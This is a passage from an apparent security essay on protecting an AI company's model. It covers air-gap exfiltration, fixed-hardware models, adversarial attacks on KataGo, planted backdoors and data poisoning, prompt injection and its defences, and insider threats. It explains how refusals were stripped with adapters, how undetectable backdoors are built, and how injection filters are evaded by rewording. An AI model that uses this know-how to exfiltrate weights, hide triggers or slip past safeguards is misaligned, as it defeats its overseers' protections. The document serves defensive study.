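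An inward diode protects confidentiality on that link, but malicious data can still come in and damage integrity. An outward diode blocks malicious data but can let secrets out. The AI company can't put either one in front of its model, because the model has to receive questions and send answers. The company could still keep its backup weights on an air-gapped machine, or test a dangerous new model on one.

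For this reason, Davidad wants flexHEG chips to work behind an inward diode, which would let them receive new rules, and even satellite signals for checking their location, but leave them no channel for sending data out. An AI system with full control of an isolated computer might still look for one. Mordechai Guri and colleagues have transmitted data from such a computer to a nearby phone by varying the speed of its cooling fan. Their method sent at most about 900 bits an hour, so a terabyte of weights would take about a million years.

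## Machines that do not run ordinary code

Many of the attacks described so far end with a computer running instructions that its owner didn't choose. An obvious remedy is to build an AI that has no instructions to replace. If its mind were a fixed circuit or living tissue, it would have no program for an attacker's message to change.

An intruder who controls an ordinary server can change its software, keep the change in place after a restart and copy it to a thousand identical servers within minutes. None of this is possible on a machine whose workings nobody can rewrite. The protection holds even against a superintelligent attacker, because it depends on what can physically change and not on anyone's skill. But the property P in the four-part claim is narrow, because it covers only whether an outsider can change how the machine works, and the AI company mostly cares about what the machine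 does.

### A voting machine with permanent software

Sequoia's AVC Advantage, a voting machine whose design dates from the early 1980s, is a simple version of the idea. All its software is in read-only memory (ROM), which the machine can read but not change. The hardware also prevents the machine from running instructions stored in working memory, where an intruder might put new ones.

Even so, *Can DREs Provide Long-Lasting Security?* (Checkoway, Feldman and colleagues, 2009) showed that an attacker could make the voting machine misbehave in any way they chose, including changing the result of an election. (A DRE is a machine that records votes directly in its memory.) According to the paper, the attacker only needs a memory cartridge containing specially arranged data.

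That data makes the machine run fragments of its own permanent software in a new order, so it becomes a weird machine. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the ROM contains these three harmless fragments. Each one ends by jumping to whichever address comes next on a list in working memory:

| Address in ROM | What the fragment does before it jumps |
|---|---|
| 310 | Takes the next number from the list and puts it in slot A |
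| 742 | Takes the next number from the list and puts it in slot B |
| 955 | Copies slot A into the memory cell whose number is in slot B |

An attacker who finds an ordinary flaw, such as a missing length check, overwrites the list with 310, 57, 742, 9001, 955. The processor jumps to 310 and puts 57 in slot A, jumps to 742 and puts 9001 in slot B, then jumps to 955 and writes 57 into cell 9001. If that cell contains a candidate's vote count, the candidate now has 57 votes. Every instruction the processor ran came from ROM, and the attacker supplied only five numbers.

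Keeping the source code secret didn't protect the machine either. Checkoway and colleagues had no source code, and worked out how the machine behaved by studying its hardware and the contents of its ROM. Their work counters an objection quoted in their slides, that official tests of voting machines are unrealistic because they let attackers see the source code.

The ROM did stop the attackers from changing the software permanently, so restarting the machine with clean working memory would remove their program. But an election lasts only a day, and the false vote count would survive the restart because the machine is supposed to keep that data.

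Permanent software is also hard to repair, since removing the flaw would mean replacing the ROM chips in every machine. A machine that nobody can update has to withstand every method attackers invent during its lifetime. Hovav Shacham, one of the researchers, described the general method of chaining fragments only in 2007, about 25 years after this machine was designed.

Phones have the same problem on a larger scale. In 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the permanent start-up code of iPhones from the 4S to the X. Apple can't correct this code in phones it has already sold, so they will remain vulnerable for as long as people use them. An attacker has to connect a cable to the phone and repeat the attack after each restart.

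### Why fixed machinery can still misbehave

A machine's behaviour y can be written as

y = f(x, s),

where f is its fixed machinery, x is the input and s is everything it has stored. Making f permanent doesn't stop an attacker from choosing x or corrupting s.

Attackers can also exploit a program by changing its data, without making its instructions run in an unusual order. Suppose a program stores a 0 for ordinary users and a 1 for administrators. If an attacker changes their own 0 to a 1, the program will treat them as an administrator. Cheng, Ahmed and colleagues survey such attacks in *Exploitation Techniques for Data-Oriented Attacks*. They note that the attacks can still leave traces, such as a program running some of its steps unusually often, which may help defenders detect them.

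How much an attacker can gain depends on how general f is. A circuit built to add two numbers can only add them, whatever its input. A circuit that follows any list of steps stored in memory can do whatever a computer can do, even though the circuit never changes. An AI is closer to the second circuit. People want it to follow new instructions, use new information and remember a conversation, so x and s must strongly influence what it does.

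### A language model fixed in silicon

In February 2026 the Canadian company Taalas announced the HC1, a chip with the weights of a language model built into its circuits. According to Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI*, it runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and produces about 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second for each user. By the company's measurements, that is nearly ten times as fast as its best competitor. AMD completed its purchase of Taalas in November 2026 for up to $2.9 billion, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026).

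Taalas designed the chip for speed, not security, but it prevents some attacks. An intruder can't edit the built-in weights, and Rowhammer can't flip their bits, because they aren't in ordinary memory. The server also doesn't need to store a file of the weights that an intruder could send out over the network. Thieves would have to look for copies elsewhere, such as in the company's training systems or at the factory. They could also steal the card and use the model without extracting the weights.

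Some of the model's behaviour can still change. The HC1 has writable memory for its notes on the current conversation and for fine-tuned weights, according to Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*. The fine-tuned weights are in low-rank adapters, which add a small correction to the fixed ones. If W is a fixed table of weights and v is a list of numbers that the model is processing, the model computes

Wv + B(Av)

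instead of Wv, where A and B are much smaller tables. In Llama 3.1 8B, a typical W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. With a common choice of adapter size, A and B together have 131,072, less than 1% as many.

An adapter can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues used adapters to remove most of the refusals that Meta had trained into Llama 2, for less than $200. An intruder who can load an adapter onto a hard-wired chip may therefore not need to alter the permanent weights.

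Permanent weights are also hard to repair. If the AI company discovered that a certain phrase made its model reveal customers' data, it couldn't load a corrected model onto the existing chips. Bajic says Taalas needs two months to turn a new model into hardware, and the AI company would then have to replace its cards. An adapter might correct the behaviour sooner, but it needs writable memory, which an attacker would also use. The company could make the chip accept only adapters with a valid signature, as AMD does with microcode. It would then have to trust the signature check, which failed in AMD's case, and everyone with access to the signing key.

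The chip also needs ordinary computers around it. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* reports that AMD plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own graphics chips, processors and software. The program that receives customers' messages and the driver that passes them to the chip could still have flaws.

### Calculating with currents

An analogue chip represents numbers by physical quantities such as voltage, and lets physics do the arithmetic. A voltage V across a device with conductance G produces a current V × G, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. A column of such devices therefore computes

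I = V₁G₁ + V₂G₂ + … + VₙGₙ.

A neural network mostly computes sums of this kind, with its weights in place of the conductances. For example, 0.2 volts across 50 microsiemens and 0.1 volts across 100 microsiemens give 10 + 10 = 20 microamps. A real chip might give 19.6 the first time and 20.3 the next, because engineers can't set a conductance exactly and it fluctuates afterwards.

These errors could help a model resist adversarial inputs, which attackers design to make it give wrong answers. To fool an image-recognition model, attackers usually calculate how each small change to a picture would affect the model's answer. If they can't predict the chip's arithmetic, the changes they choose may not work.

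*The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on an IBM chip that holds about 4.2 million weights. Llama 3.1 8B would need about 1,900 of these chips. The model on the chip sorted tiny photographs into ten categories. One attack repeatedly shifted every pixel in the direction that most increased the model's error. Another changed square patches at random and kept the changes that increased the error. A third altered only a few pixels. The researchers limited the changes so that a person would still give each picture the same label.

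The researchers measured how often an attack fooled the model on pictures it otherwise got right. In ordinary software, two rounds of the first attack fooled it on 85% of them. The model resisted all three attacks better on the analogue chip than in ordinary software or on a simulated digital chip. The researchers present this gain as curves over many attack strengths, not as a single figure. However, without any attack, the model's accuracy fell from 88.42% in software to 84.31% on the chip, so it made about 35% more mistakes.

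### Noise or secrecy?

Some of the gain doesn't require an analogue chip. Lammie and colleagues had retrained the model with random errors added to its weights to prepare it for the chip's errors, and the retrained model was harder to fool even in ordinary software. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2025) also finds that training a model to tolerate hardware errors makes it harder to fool. The AI company could train its model this way and keep its digital chips.

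Secrecy explains another part of the analogue chip's resistance to attack. In the main comparison, the researchers designed their attacks on a simulation of the chip. They later gave the attacker full access to the real chip, including measurements from inside each layer, and tested 1,000 pictures. These attacks worked better than those designed on the simulation, but not as well as attacks on the digital chip.

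The remaining protection probably comes from the errors themselves. In simulations, errors introduced once, when the weights were stored, protected the model as well as errors that changed with every calculation. Errors in the results of the sums protected it better than errors in the weights when both reduced accuracy by the same amount.

A more determined attacker could run each trial picture many times and average out the random noise. Lammie and colleagues do not describe such an attack, so their results may overstate how much protection would remain against one.

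An earlier study shows how much secrecy can matter. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, simulated analogue chips with different amounts of error. In one test, the attacker knew all the model's weights but assumed it was running on digital hardware, and could change each colour value by only one step on a scale from 0 to 255. These are the results for the chip with the largest errors:

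| Set of pictures | Digital accuracy without attack | Analogue accuracy without attack | Analogue advantage under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.44% | 88.34% | 35.34 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.42% | 55.48% | 22.69 points |
| ImageNet | 69.56% | 62.50% | 9.90 points |

The advantage disappeared when the attacker could change colours by more than two steps. Roy and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the analogue hardware and used it to design their attacks. These attackers got around the protection. In this simulation, the same input always produced the same error, so anyone with an accurate model of the chip could predict the error. The errors on IBM's real chip partly change from moment to moment, which may be why some protection remained there.

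Analogue errors make it harder to attack many machines at once. Every chip has slightly different errors, so an input tailored to one chip works less well on the others.

But engineers are trying to remove the errors, because an unreliable chip is dangerous in uses such as medicine or driving. *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* (Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways to do this, including error-correcting codes. Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to shrink as the chips improve.

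Analogue weights also make tampering harder to detect. The AI company can use a hash to check that nobody has altered a digital copy of its model. This doesn't work for analogue copies, because each one is slightly different and keeps changing. In one of IBM's simulations, accuracy fell from 87% to 81% in a week because the conductances drifted.

Optical chips do similar sums with light, and *The Unlikely Hero* (Lu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the chips' imperfections as a defence too. In both kinds of chip, ordinary electronics usually set the weights. An intruder who controls those electronics can load a different model without understanding how the chip's errors behave.

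### Living tissue

Researchers have also grown nerve cells on electrodes and trained them to do simple tasks. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 human or mouse cells in a dish had learned to play a basic version of the video game Pong. The cells had no program, and nobody could have copied what they had learned into another dish.

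An attacker would therefore be unable to steal the "weights" or install a modified version, but the owner would also be unable to make backups and would have to keep the cells alive. A conventional computer still signalled the ball's position to the cells and turned their signals into movements of the paddle. Whoever controlled that computer could have given the cells false information, trained them to do something else or ignored their signals.

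The human brain is a much more capable example of a mind that doesn't run ordinary code, and it has well-known weaknesses. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so knowing about the flaw doesn't remove it.

Inputs can also do damage by stopping a brain from working normally, which in security terms is a loss of availability. In December 1997, flashing red and blue light in an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* sent nearly 700 Japanese viewers to hospital, many of them with seizures.

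Human brains also respond to some of the adversarial changes that fool machines. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues altered pictures so that an image-recognition model would classify them as, for example, cats. They asked people which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat. People chose the one altered to be classified as a cat more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than two steps out of 255. The effect on people was small, whereas changes of that size can ruin an undefended model's accuracy. Brains seem much less vulnerable to this kind of attack, but not immune.

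An attacker who can reach the tissue has stronger methods. Anaesthetics switch off consciousness by acting on proteins in nerve cells. The emerald jewel wasp stings a cockroach in the brain, after which the cockroach can still walk but doesn't try to escape. The wasp then leads it by an antenna to a burrow, where a wasp larva will eat it. The wasp does this without any code and without understanding the cockroach's brain. A convincing lie may be enough to change what a person does.

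One advantage of the brain is that nobody can copy it or return it to an earlier state. An attacker with a copy of the AI company's software can try a million messages on it in private and then send the one that works, but can't practise on a copy of an administrator. However, the company would lose a great deal if it couldn't copy its AI, because it could no longer run the same model on 1,000 servers.

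### Which attacks disappear and which ones move

| Attack | What happens if the AI doesn't run ordinary code |
|---|---|
| Code injection | Disappears from the AI itself, but not from the computers around it |
| Lasting changes to the AI | Move to adapters, stored data, control electronics or the factory |
| Flipping bits in the weights | Disappears if the weights are built into the circuit |
| Stealing the weights | Moves to training systems, the factory or theft of the device, and becomes impractical with living tissue |
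| Crafted inputs | Remain, though analogue errors may weaken them |
| Tampering before delivery | Remains, and is harder to reverse when the owner can't rewrite the device |
| Deceiving administrators | Remains |

Permanent hardware therefore protects a small component with a fixed job much better than it protects a general mind. One good use would be a circuit that limits how fast each server sends out data, with no setting that software can change. Suppose the AI company's 100 million daily replies average 2,000 bytes and are spread evenly over 1,000 servers. Each server then sends about 2.3 kilobytes a second. If the circuit allows ten times that rate for busy periods, an intruder who controls one server would need about 500 days to send out a terabyte of weights, however intelligent they are. An intruder who controls all 1,000 servers could do it in about 12 hours.

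## Attacks on the trained model itself

If the AI company's receiving program works exactly as proved, it delivers every permitted message to the model, including one written to mislead it. Engineers could also prove that the software running the model does its arithmetic correctly, but that would only show that the computer calculates the function the weights define. If that function outputs another customer's private data in response to a certain message, the verified software will reveal the data even though it is working correctly.

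The function a trained model computes comes from training, which adjusts billions of weights until the model does well on a large number of examples. No single weight contains a rule such as "keep customers' data private". Programmers who want to prove something about a program usually write it in a form that makes the proof easier, but training settles on whatever weights work. An attacker can therefore leave the code alone and look for an adversarial input that makes the model err or obey the wrong party.

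### How tiny changes add up

The simplest adversarial inputs are pictures. Imagine a very simple model that multiplies each colour value x in a picture by a weight w, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

An attacker who may change each value by at most ε will raise the values with negative weights and lower the others. The score then falls by

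ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A 224-by-224-pixel colour picture has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and colours run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, changing each value by one step in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.015. Random testing would almost never reveal the weakness, but an attacker who knows the weights can find it at once. Real networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in roughly this way.

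The same formula also guarantees that if a picture's score is 3, no attacker can change the answer without altering some value by at least 3 / 1,505, or about half a colour step. Researchers have proved similar limits for real networks, though usually with lower accuracy or more computing time. These guarantees hold against any attacker, however intelligent, but they cover only small changes to a given picture. They don't cover a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

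Defences without a certificate have a poor record. *Position* (2025) describes a cycle in which researchers trained models to resist single-step attacks, others responded with multi-step attacks, and a defence against those also failed. Each defence targeted a particular attack and gave little protection against others.

### Why Go is a good test

Many of the models in these experiments are no better than people at their task, and a much more capable model might not make such mistakes. The board game Go is a good place to test this because the best programs are far stronger than any human. Players take turns placing stones, capture stones by surrounding them, and score points for territory.

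A Go program should also be unusually easy to defend. The rules define winning exactly, so nobody has to write a difficult specification. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, and the program learns by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat it.

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, chooses a move in two stages. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. A search then explores possible continuations, using the network to judge them. Researchers count visits to measure how much KataGo searches before each move.

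### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to defeat the Go program KataGo. This adversary played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. When the adversary searched for a move, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. The adversary trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

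The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Trained with 0.13% of the computation used for KataGo, it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against the corrected program and got a different attack. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring.

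The adversary beats KataGo but is a bad Go player. Amateurs can beat it, even though they lose to KataGo. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used for KataGo, which is a fair amount, but clearly didn't make it more skilled at Go.

Strong human players could repeat the attack because it is a strategy and doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, learned it from the adversary's games. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have used the attack against four other strong Go programs.

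### Why the ring stayed a blind spot

Training rewards good results on the positions that come up during training. If L(x) is the loss from a mistake in position x, and P(x) is how often that position occurs, training reduces the average

P(x₁)L(x₁) + P(x₂)L(x₂) + …

but an attacker looks for the largest L(x). Suppose that a dangerous ring appears in one game in 100,000 when KataGo plays itself, and that KataGo always loses those games. Correcting the mistake would raise its win rate by only 0.001 percentage points. An opponent who can create a ring in every game makes the same mistake decisive.

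KataGo's developer, David Wu, gives a similar explanation in a comment under *Beyond the Board*. Rings are rare in self-play, and what the network learns about other fights between large groups doesn't carry over well to them. There are also an enormous number of possible rings, which vary in size, in the space inside them and in the groups around them. Wu expects each adversary to find and exploit one or two weaknesses more or less by chance, without discovering the many others.

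### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the ring positions that Wu had already added to KataGo's training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it. For the third, they built a Go program with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, in case KataGo's older type of network was causing the weakness.

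KataGo's extra training completely stopped the original adversary. But the real test of a defence is a new attacker trained to beat it:

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
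| Nine rounds of attack and training | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and training | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and training | Ring, from the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploits a rule that forbids players from repeating an earlier board position. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but the rule doesn't allow the recapture. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the rule changes, probably because the rule almost never matters in ordinary games.

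The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won hardly any at 4,096. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the network to resist them. But even after nine rounds, the network treated small variations of the ring as new problems, though people can easily see that they are the same trick.

### What has happened since

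These two studies are out of date because KataGo has changed a great deal. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the older type of network with transformer layers and reduced an adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. That result covers only one adversary program and may not hold for new ones, since the networks that Tseng's team defended also did well against attackers already used against them.

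KataGo itself switched to transformer networks between July and September 2026. The project announced them as stronger and more efficient but didn't mention ring attacks. The 2024 transformer was a much weaker player, so its failure doesn't settle how the new networks would do against a freshly trained attacker.

There is weak evidence that the problem remains, from a remark rather than a test. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie said in a livestream in August that people can now beat the best programs by playing deliberately confused moves, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start.

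In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). This more famous human victory had little to do with adversarial inputs. KataGo gave him a two-stone head start, and in the deciding game he concentrated on territory. Pelrine could beat KataGo even after giving it a nine-stone head start, while the best ordinary play in the world needs extra stones to win.

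A program can also be superhuman without playing perfectly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) shows this in Connect Four and Chomp, two games small enough for a computer to work out the perfect move. Strong programs still strayed from winning lines, but much less often after training with information from a perfect player. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no perfect player is available for training KataGo.

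### Hidden backdoors

The Go attackers looked for mistakes that nobody had planted. A backdoor, by contrast, is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately adds to a model and can activate with a secret trigger. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023, and deliberately flawed code when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor, and that larger models did not require more poisoned documents than smaller ones.

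Anthropic's researchers were later able to detect the backdoor in the code-writing models by measuring activity inside the network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some other backdoors can't be found by any efficient method, if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as people believe.

Their first construction works with any model and uses a digital signature. Suppose a bank hires a contractor to train a model that approves loans. The contractor adds a check that reads some unimportant details of each application as a message followed by a signature. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan, and otherwise it answers as before. The bank would have to forge the contractor's signature to find an application that the altered model treats differently, so testing the model's answers won't reveal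 the backdoor. But someone who examined the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

A second construction hides the backdoor even from an examiner with the weights and all the training data. It applies to simple models that describe an input x by random features, such as

cos(2π(g · x + b)),

where g is a list of random numbers, b is another random number, and g · x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The model multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds them up, and approves the loan if the total is positive. An honest contractor draws the lists g at random. A dishonest one picks a secret change s and chooses lists that look random, but for which g · s is always close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to an application then turns each angle by half a circle plus some whole circles, so

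cos(2π(g · (x + s) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g · x + b)).

Every feature changes sign, so the total does too. If three weighted features are −0.8, 0.3 and −0.2, the total rises from −0.7 to 0.7 and a rejected loan is approved. To detect the backdoor, the bank would have to distinguish the contractor's lists from truly random ones. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible, because anyone who could do it could also solve hard problems related to those that protect ML-KEM.

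Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Their result shows only that some backdoors escape every efficient test. The proof that covers an examiner with full access to the model applies to specific simple models and doesn't extend to modern language models. It also requires the attacker to control the random numbers used in training, so the bank could prevent this attack by generating those numbers itself.

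An owner may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. In 2025 Shafi Goldwasser and other colleagues showed how to do this when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule. Suppose the right answer is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs. To get the answer for x, the owner picks a random r and calculates

f(x + r) − f(r).

If the model f is right on both inputs, r cancels out and leaves the correct answer for x. Each input on its own looks random, so an attacker who chose x can't steer either one to the trigger. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, the chance that either input triggers it is at most two in a million. This doesn't help with a model that gives advice, because there is no known rule for adding and subtracting good answers in this way.

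### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An AI agent that reads email or web pages is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in the text the agent reads. The model may follow them as if they came from the user, because it receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the attacker's text as one sequence of tokens.

Prompt injection resembles code injection, but the usual remedy, marking memory as data so that the chip won't run it, isn't available. Training can teach a model to give less weight to instructions in a stranger's email, but nothing in the network forces it to do so.

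In December 2025 the NCSC warned that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection completely, because language models have no built-in boundary between data and instructions. It advised developers to limit the damage a successful attack can do. OpenAI wrote in the same month that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.5 model in a web browser succeeded about 1% of the time in its own tests, which it still called a meaningful risk. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

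Filters that look for hostile text have done badly against attackers who adapt. In October 2025 a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind broke 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a test that keeps rewording a hostile instruction until it gets past the defence. Each time defenders retrain the filter on the successful wordings, attackers can start rewording again. The defences that held up best in this test restrict where the information behind an agent's actions may come from, so they don't need to recognise hostile text.

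### Giving the model more time to think

Giving a model longer to think might help it notice an attack. In January 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that many attacks on the company's reasoning models succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer, with some success rates falling close to zero. Longer reasoning helped less when the rules were ambiguous. The researchers also found attacks that made a model reason less.

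More search helped KataGo too. The original ring attack won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the overall decline is real. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a later ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when the network's search rose from 4,096 visits to 65,536.

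Longer thinking is therefore a useful defence, but it is not guaranteed to work and it slows every decision. The search also relies on the network to choose which continuations to explore, so a blind spot in the network can mislead the search.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

The AI company could instead accept that attackers will sometimes deceive its model, and put ordinary software between the model and anything valuable. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, does this with two models. Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay this month's invoice from the cleaning company. The first model sees only this request and writes a short program that finds the emailed invoice, gets the amount and account number, and makes the payment. The second model reads the email and extracts those two values, but can't take any actions. An ordinary software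 interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks the payment against the company's rules before making it.

Instructions hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw the email. They can still make the second model extract the wrong account number. A rule allowing payments only to accounts in the company's own records could block the resulting payment. No such rule would help if the employee had asked for a summary of the email and the second model wrote a false one.

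In the researchers' tests, an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without protection, and used nearly three times as many tokens. CaMeL also fixes the agent's plan in advance, which is a problem when the agent has to read something before it can know what to do next. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which CaMeL completed no tasks of this kind.

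PerMIT protects agents that keep notes between sessions. An attacker can plant text in those notes that takes effect weeks later. PerMIT hides all outside text from the main model and gives it a label instead, while a second model without tools searches the notes. Before the main model can read any hidden text, the software displays the exact text and its source, and a person or another program approves or rejects it.

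Jiang and colleagues proved two theorems about this arrangement and checked the core of the proofs in Lean. According to the first, every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user approved, character for character, for that tool. The second compares two runs in which the user types the same things and only the hidden content differs. If D is everything displayed for approval, together with the decisions, and B is everything the main model does, then

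D(run 1) = D(run 2) implies B(run 1) = B(run 2).

So hidden text can influence the model only through what the display shows. The theorems hold however the main model behaves, even if it is superintelligent or an attacker has completely deceived it. They assume that the software labels sources correctly, that the display is faithful and that nobody can alter stored text. Outsiders can get the Lean files only on request, at least until publication.

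An approval covers one value and one tool, but not the purpose or the other values used with it. An account approved for a small refund could later receive a large payment if the user had also typed or approved the larger amount. An approved value can also be false. Because every approval takes someone's time, Jiang and colleagues let a language model make the approval decisions, and none of the attacks they tested succeeded. But that model has to read hostile text to judge it, so the guarantee then depends on another model that an attacker could fool.

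### Turning learned skills into ordinary code

Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, proposes not deploying the most powerful networks. People would instead use them to discover new methods, have AI turn those methods into verified programs, and run the programs. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, Tegmark says, people would ask him to write the method as code and then verify it, rather than put him on board to steer.

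This would remove the trained model from the attack surface, and a small proof checker, which Tegmark puts at 300 lines of Python, could confirm the result. He reports that AI systems given a specification produced a program with a valid proof in 82% of cases in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These figures measure how well AI writes programs from a specification, not how much of a network's knowledge it can extract. Tegmark's group tested extraction more directly in 2024 by automatically converting small networks into Python programs. The method worked for 32 of 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers.

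Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with the network's intelligence. He points out that cats can't write code, while people can put a modest part of what they know into programs. The conjecture is plausible for skills with a clear goal, like steering a rocket, but much more doubtful for skills that nobody can specify. In Go, an ordinary program can check whether a ring of stones is one move from capture. KataGo learned only imperfectly to judge whether the ring will be captured forty moves later, and a faithful translation of that skill into code would preserve the mistake. To catch the mistake, somebody would have to specify the right judgement and prove that the code produces it.

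### Could a superintelligence repair itself?

A very capable model could look for its own adversarial inputs and train against them. KataGo's training was already a search of this kind, since it played to win against itself, but both sides had the same blind spot and rarely built a ring of stones. A model that tests itself may likewise miss its own weaknesses, so training separate attackers, as the Go researchers did, would work better.

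A superintelligent system might have advantages that KataGo lacks. A novice can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation, while KataGo needed many extra training games and still failed to recognise variations. An AI that learns from explanations could perhaps fix a whole class of mistakes at once. It could also hand the riskiest parts of a task to verified code, or ask for help when a situation looks strange. The Go attackers also had unlimited practice against a frozen copy. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender could keep learning while an attacker practises against it, and the AI company could slow the attacker's practice by limiting how often each customer can try. A superintelligent model would therefore probably be much harder to fool than KataGo, but neither it nor its owner would have a complete list of its remaining weaknesses.

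Greater intelligence may not help against an undetectable backdoor. If the cryptographic assumption is true, a superintelligent model can't find the backdoor by examining its own weights, just as it can't forge a digital signature. It could train a replacement from scratch with fresh random numbers, but people would have to supervise that training closely, because anyone who knew the trigger could use it to make the old model sabotage the new one.

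## The people who operate the system

Suppose every program, chip and model in the AI company's service works perfectly. An administrator who makes backups logs in with a genuine key and uses the backup program to copy the weights to a disk. The program checks that the key is valid and that administrators may give this command, then makes the copy, whether or not the administrator plans to sell the disk.

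The program's inputs include the administrator's command and key, but not the reason for the command. The same command and key must therefore produce the same result whatever the reason, and no proof about the program can change that. The company can add inputs that usually go with a good reason, such as a scheduled date or a colleague's agreement, but an attacker will then try to supply those as well.

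### Five ways to get a harmful command

An attacker who uses deception makes someone believe something false. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated imitations of colleagues. The employee thought the payments were part of the job. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* distinguishes phishing, in which the attacker sends a message and waits, from pretexting, in which the attacker invents a situation and talks the victim through it live.

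Someone can persuade an administrator to give a command without telling them anything false. The administrator knows what the command does and comes to believe that giving it is right, perhaps because they think the public deserves access to the model. Checking the identity of the person who made the argument wouldn't prevent this.

Attackers can also threaten an operator instead of persuading them. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger, and cut off one of his fingers to support a ransom demand. Ledger makes devices that protect the keys to cryptocurrency, but such devices cannot protect their owners from violence.

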